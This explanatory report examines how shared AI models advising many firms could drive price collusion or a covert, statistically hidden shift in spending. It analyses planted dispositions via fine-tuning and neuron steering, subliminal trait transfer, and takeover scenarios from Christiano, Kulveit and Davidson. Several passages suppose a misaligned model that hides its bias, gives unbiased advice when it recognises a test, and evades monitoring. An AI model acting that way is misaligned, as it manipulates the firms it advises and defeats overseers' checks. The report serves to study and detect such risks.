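If the model undercuts slow rivals, they have a reason to adopt one too. Prices may then stay low or rise, depending on how the firms set up their models. Lee cites field evidence from the German petrol market, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. That software was not based on language models, but the finding suggests that a test with a single user can miss what happens once rivals adopt the software too.

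### When being different doesn't pay

In the earlier example of two firms and two projects, sharing a model made both firms worse off. In these pricing experiments, however, firms often earn more when they all use the model, so they have little reason to give it up. A grocer still gains at first by undercutting its rivals, but the expected price war removes the incentive to do so.

The same could happen with other decisions that firms make often and rivals can easily observe, such as delivery fees or discounts. It is less likely with new shops or acquisitions, which are unlike the decisions in the simulations, where firms made the same simple choice hundreds of times and could respond to each other in the next round. The investment decision in the Cournot experiment is closer to strategy, but we can learn little about collusion from it because investing the maximum was nearly always best,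 even when the firms restricted output.

The simulations also leave out much of what limits high prices in a real market. They have between two and six firms, customers follow a fixed formula, and no new coffee shop can open when a cup costs $2.05. There is also no manager to step in when the price seems wrong.

The quick feedback that helps restaurants choose different menus can also help them keep prices high, because each can punish a rival's discount as soon as it sees one.

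## Could one misaligned model steer many firms at once?

In the pricing experiments, the models pursued profit, as instructed. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer and users did not intend. If many firms took its advice, it could redirect billions of dollars while changing each firm's plans too little for anyone there to notice. Experiments support several parts of this scenario, but there is no publicly documented case.

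### Where a common push could come from

A misaligned model that pushed many firms in the same direction would do so to serve its own aim, such as getting more data centres built. Firms can also be pushed in the same direction without a misaligned model. Language models have dispositions that nobody intended, such as the tendency to overrate AI, and these can tilt the advice to every client the same way. A developer could also plant a disposition deliberately, as could an intruder who tampers with the training data or the software that runs the model.

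At first, the advice might look the same in all three cases. But suppose a grocer rules out AI projects. A model that overrated AI would go back to ordinary advice about shops and lunches, whereas one that aimed for more data centres might suggest a merger with a company that builds them. The second model might also give unbiased advice whenever it recognised a test, so passing a test would be weaker evidence that it was safe.

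A misaligned model could have a large combined effect only if many firms used it, its advice leaned in a consistent direction, and managers followed enough of it. The bias would also have to go unnoticed, since firms could otherwise correct for it or change supplier.

A misaligned model could steer many firms at once without its copies communicating, because every firm that uses the model runs the same policy, the rule that turns its inputs into outputs. In Lee's pricing experiment, firms with the same model all chose the same opening price before they could see anyone else's. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages while they attacked another company's systems. If copies of a model pushed many firms' budgets in the same direction because of their shared policy, investigators would have no such messages to find.

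### Moving $4 billion in small steps

Suppose 200 large retailers each have a budget of $1 billion and would normally spend an average of 20% of it on automation. A model they all use raises that average to 22%. The retailers then move an average of $20 million each to automation, or $4 billion in total.

Suppose also that the share varies between retailers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A retailer that spends 22% would see nothing odd, because about 42% of retailers would have spent more than that anyway. It would also have little reason to investigate. If the $20 million returned five percentage points less than it could have elsewhere, the retailer would lose $1 million a year, which may be less than the cost of finding out why.

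Someone with all 200 budgets could do better, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. The standard error, which measures how far such an average typically strays by chance, is

10 / √200 ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The 2-point shift is 2.8 times as large. The table gives the chance that a standard statistical test, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would detect it.

| Data available | Standard error | Chance of detection |
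|---|---|---|
| One retailer, normal average known | 10 points | 5% |
| 200 retailers, normal average known | 0.7 points | 81% |
| 200 retailers that use the model and 200 that don't | 1.0 point | 52% |
| 200 retailers, normal average known, budgets correlated at 0.05 | 2.3 points | 14% |

The 81% figure depends on investigators knowing what the retailers would have spent without the model. In practice, they would have to estimate that baseline, for example from similar retailers that don't use the model, which would add error.

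The last row shows what happens when something else affects all the retailers. If wages rise, many will spend more on automation at the same time. Even a correlation of 0.05 between their budgets is enough to hide the shift, and adding more retailers can't bring the standard error below about 2.2 points. Comparing them with non-users would help only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

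Detection would also be harder if investigators didn't know which spending category to test. If they tested 20 categories and tightened the test to avoid false alarms, the chance of detection in the best case would fall from 81% to about 42%.

### Dispositions that nobody chose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers choose between pairs of tasks or questions and start work on the one they chose. The models shared many preferences. They favoured explaining concepts over recommending products, and technical and scientific work over real estate. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

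Two models' rankings of question types typically correlated at about 0.79. For occupational tasks, which more closely resemble a business agent's work, the correlation was 0.5 to 0.6, and for several pairs it was near zero. Models from different developers may therefore push firms in different directions on longer tasks.

A model that prefers working on technical tasks also won't necessarily recommend technical investments. The result closest to business advice is that all 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. By the study's estimates, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The experiment did not test whether the same reluctance affects the advice itself. If it did, executives at many firms would hear too little about the flaws in their plans.

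### Planting a disposition

Buchanan and Foster showed how to give a model a chosen attitude to risk. They calculated how strongly a client with that attitude would prefer one investment to another, then trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to match those preferences. One version was meant to almost ignore risk (β = 0.0001) and the other to be more cautious (β = 0.0045). On pairs of investments that were not in the training data, the two versions had β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. Based on their standard errors, both targets fall just outside, but the differences are too small to matter in practice.

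The two versions differ enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a grocer compares a safe plan, with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one, with 9% and 30%. The version that almost ignores risk ranks the risky plan higher, with a score of 8.9 against 6.0, while the cautious version ranks the safe plan higher, with 5.4 against 4.6.

Buchanan and Foster present this as a way for clients to get a model that shares their attitude to risk. A supplier could use the same method without telling its clients. The altered versions were also less likely to favour one of two identical options because of its label or position, so a client that checked for erratic answers might have preferred them to the original.

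Someone can change a model's advice without training it further. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) added a fixed amount to a single artificial neuron, one of the many numbers a model calculates as it processes each fragment of text. They left the prompt and the rest of the model unchanged. They tested five open models this way on Lee and colleagues' set of 427 shares, with balanced evidence for buying and selling. In four of the models, changing the amount could move the decisions from nearly always selling to nearly always buying.

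General ability hardly declined. On seven standard tests, no score changed by more than 1.6 percentage points, and none of the declines was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. A firm that compared models only by their test scores would probably not notice the change.

Park and colleagues also had one of the models, Qwen3-8B, research the latest earnings calls of 417 companies. It chose its own search queries and which passages to open, then wrote a short investment memo. The model was normally optimistic in this task, and the researchers adjusted the neuron to make it neutral. The emphasis on bad news rose by 88% in the searches, 41% in the passages the model opened and 74% in the memo. An adjustment towards optimism would presumably have the opposite effect. A director who checked the memo against its sources might then find nothing wrong, because the model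 had chosen the sources with the same bias.

This method requires access to the model's inner workings. Anyone who runs an open model has that access, but for a closed model only the developer, the company that hosts it or an intruder in their systems would have it. The adjustment also changes only the general leaning towards buying or selling, so someone who wanted retailers to favour one particular supplier would need a more precise method.

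### Passing a trait to another model

A disposition might spread further if developers trained new models on text from old ones. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that models can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model to love cats and have it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a second model on the rest. The second model then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

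Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in the open models they tested. It occurred with LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also usually disappeared when the introductory prompt differed from the one used in training. In one case, the second model named the wolf 97.9% of the time with the same prompt and 0.9% with a different one, compared with 8.9% before training.

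A hidden trait is less likely to affect all firms alike if it depends on the prompt, since each firm can write its own. But a vendor may give all its clients the same introductory prompt, and a tester who used a different one would miss the trait. Nief and colleagues couldn't check OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training service. Cloud and colleagues found no effect when the two models came from different base models, so a trait seems unlikely to pass from one developer's models to another's this way.

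### Influence on people who think they are deciding

A biased model's advice can steer a firm only if people there accept it. A study of writing assistants offers some evidence on how well people resist such influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their writing and in a survey afterwards.

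*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* extended this work to other subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty while an assistant suggested ways to finish their sentences. Their views moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. Views shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and a disclaimer about possible mistakes did not prevent this. About three-quarters of those who had AI support called it reasonable and balanced.

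*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how a model can steer even people who think critically about each suggestion. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. The same could apply to an executive who picks from a model's list of options. The study could not firmly establish cause and effect. Its assistant also clearly favored one side, so the result may not apply to more neutral tools.

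People also sometimes change their answers when an AI disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. If managers changed their minds as often, a model would have to recommend shifting 6 percentage points of each budget to shift an average of about 2.

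Executives may be harder to influence than these participants. They know more about their business than most people know about prison policy or blurred impressions of faces, they have colleagues who can object, and they may lose their jobs if the plan fails. But a 2-point change in one budget line is less likely to provoke an argument than the death penalty is. No experiment appears to have tested whether a covertly biased model can shift experienced managers' investment plans.

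### What a developer says about the risk

In its 2026 report on its own model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether a model used heavily by powerful organisations might exploit its access to influence their decisions for the worse. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

Anthropic's first general risk report of 2026 lists eight pathways in its table of contents, including sabotage of decisions within major governments and of research at other AI developers. None is specifically about ordinary companies' spending, although the report also has a section on other pathways. In the August edition, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused blog post about the report.

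Much of Anthropic's reasoning depends on its claim that its models probably couldn't carry out misaligned plans without its monitoring detecting some sign of them. This claim is more reassuring about a model that steals data than about one that slightly favours automation. That bias might not look suspicious in a single conversation about a retailer's budget, so monitoring would have to compare advice across many clients to detect it.

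The assessments are also Anthropic's own. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, thezvi (2026) finds that edition moderately reassuring, provided Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst.

### Three arguments for concern

Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two ways people could gradually lose control of AI. In one, AI becomes very good at improving what people can measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and society drifts away from what people value. In the other, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These systems behave well because good behaviour keeps them in use, and people give them more and more responsibility. A crisis could then cause many systems to fail at once, when people can no longer manage without them.

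The 200 retailers could be in an early stage of either process. They might all follow a model that raises this year's profit but neglects something no one measures, or one that directs money towards its own aim. The simultaneous failures Christiano describes are an extreme form of correlated bets.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that harm could follow even if no AI seeks power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, spending and cooperation. As AI replaces that contribution, people lose much of their influence over these institutions. Competition speeds this up because a firm that waits for human approval may fall behind one that doesn't.

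A manager could keep the formal right to overrule the model but lose the staff who would know when to do so. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* describes a similar process in its theory of financial markets, where investors' judgement gets worse as they rely on AI, so returning to it becomes less attractive than never having given it up. In that theory, a market can stay dependent on AI after the conditions that made it dependent have gone.

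*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is about how people could use AI to seize power. The head of an AI company, for example, might secretly train a model to be loyal to him, and that model might help build the same loyalty into its successors. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about governments and armed forces, but a secretly loyal model that advised hundreds of companies could also steer contracts and investment to its owner's allies.

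The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe needs only models with ordinary dispositions and growing reliance on them. The danger Davidson and colleagues describe requires someone to plant a loyalty in a model and keep it hidden. The experiments on attitudes to risk and single neurons show that researchers can plant a simple leaning in fairly small open models, but a loyalty that guides complex advice would be much harder to build. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would need to keep an aim of their own and hide it for a long time. None of the experiments on business or investment decisions shows a model doing that.

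### Reasons for doubt

Models from different developers may push firms in opposite directions. If half the retailers moved 2 points of their budgets towards automation and the other half moved 2 points away, total spending on automation would stay the same. But a few suppliers have most of the business market, so a push from one supplier's model would still matter. If 80 of the 200 retailers used that model, they would move $1.6 billion.

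Differences between prompts reduce the total only if they weaken the average push or reverse its direction in some firms. Suppose one retailer's prompt doubles the push to 4 points and another's removes it completely. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the average is still 2 points and the total is still $4 billion. A reduction is possible, since rewording a question sometimes greatly reduced a model's aversion to risk.

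A stronger objection to the misaligned-model scenario is that models' preferences are unstable. A misaligned model would have to pursue the same aim in thousands of separate conversations, often with no memory of the others. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models stated almost identical values but often acted differently. But they also found that more capable models had more consistent preferences, so the objection may weaken over time. It hardly applies to an unintended disposition, which can affect the model's average advice even if it appears only some of the time.

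The lack of a known case is good evidence against a large and obvious push. If a model had moved 10 percentage points of every retailer's budget, or $20 billion in total, suppliers and industry analysts would probably have noticed. The lack of a known case is much weaker evidence against a 2-point shift, because no one appears to have pooled the data needed to find one.

### Who could detect a push

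Testing the model directly is cheaper than studying firms. A tester could ask it to divide 10,000 invented budgets, which would reduce the standard error to 0.1 points if the answers varied as much as the retailers' budgets. To check for favouritism towards a supplier, the tester could swap two suppliers' names while keeping their prices and products the same. Any consistent change in the advice must come from the names, so this test needs no outside baseline. The swap would not reveal whether a model recommends too much automation in general, because automation and new shops differ in more than their names. It could also fail to detect favouritism if the model behaved differently in tests.

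Providers are best placed to compare the advice that many real clients receive. Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT Enterprise relied on such records. But a provider rarely knows what its clients then decided, and it has no comparable data on firms that use only other models. A developer that planted the disposition would also have a strong reason not to report it.

Accounting firms that audit many competing companies could compare those companies' actual spending, if their clients agreed. They would also need to know which model each company had used, which the company itself may not know. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the output of one AI system often becomes the input of another, which makes a failure hard to trace to its source. A firm could make failures easier to trace by recording the model and version behind each important recommendation. Hopkins and colleagues also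 note that large business customers can have considerable influence over their suppliers. These customers could use that influence to demand access for independent testers and advance notice of updates.

Regulators can require firms to disclose figures they would never show a rival. Financial regulators have thought most about shared models, because banks and investors that react alike can turn a small shock into a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* notes that the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund have all identified convergence through AI as an emerging risk. Regulators need to know how many institutions depend on the same model and whether they would all sell at the same time.

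The paper proposes a way to use investment records to look for shared mistakes. If investors who rely on AI make the same mistakes in good times and bad, the differences between their returns should be about as large in a crisis as in a calm market. If debt is the main problem, the differences should grow as investors sell at different speeds. Among investors the paper classifies as AI users, the differences were 1.08 times as large during stress as in calm markets, which was not a significant increase. Among the others, they were 1.41 times as large.

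This fits the theory of shared mistakes, but the data are quarterly and cover few crises, and the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to AI. The test also could not show whether anyone had planted the mistake. To find that out, regulators would need to know which models the investors used and be able to test those models.
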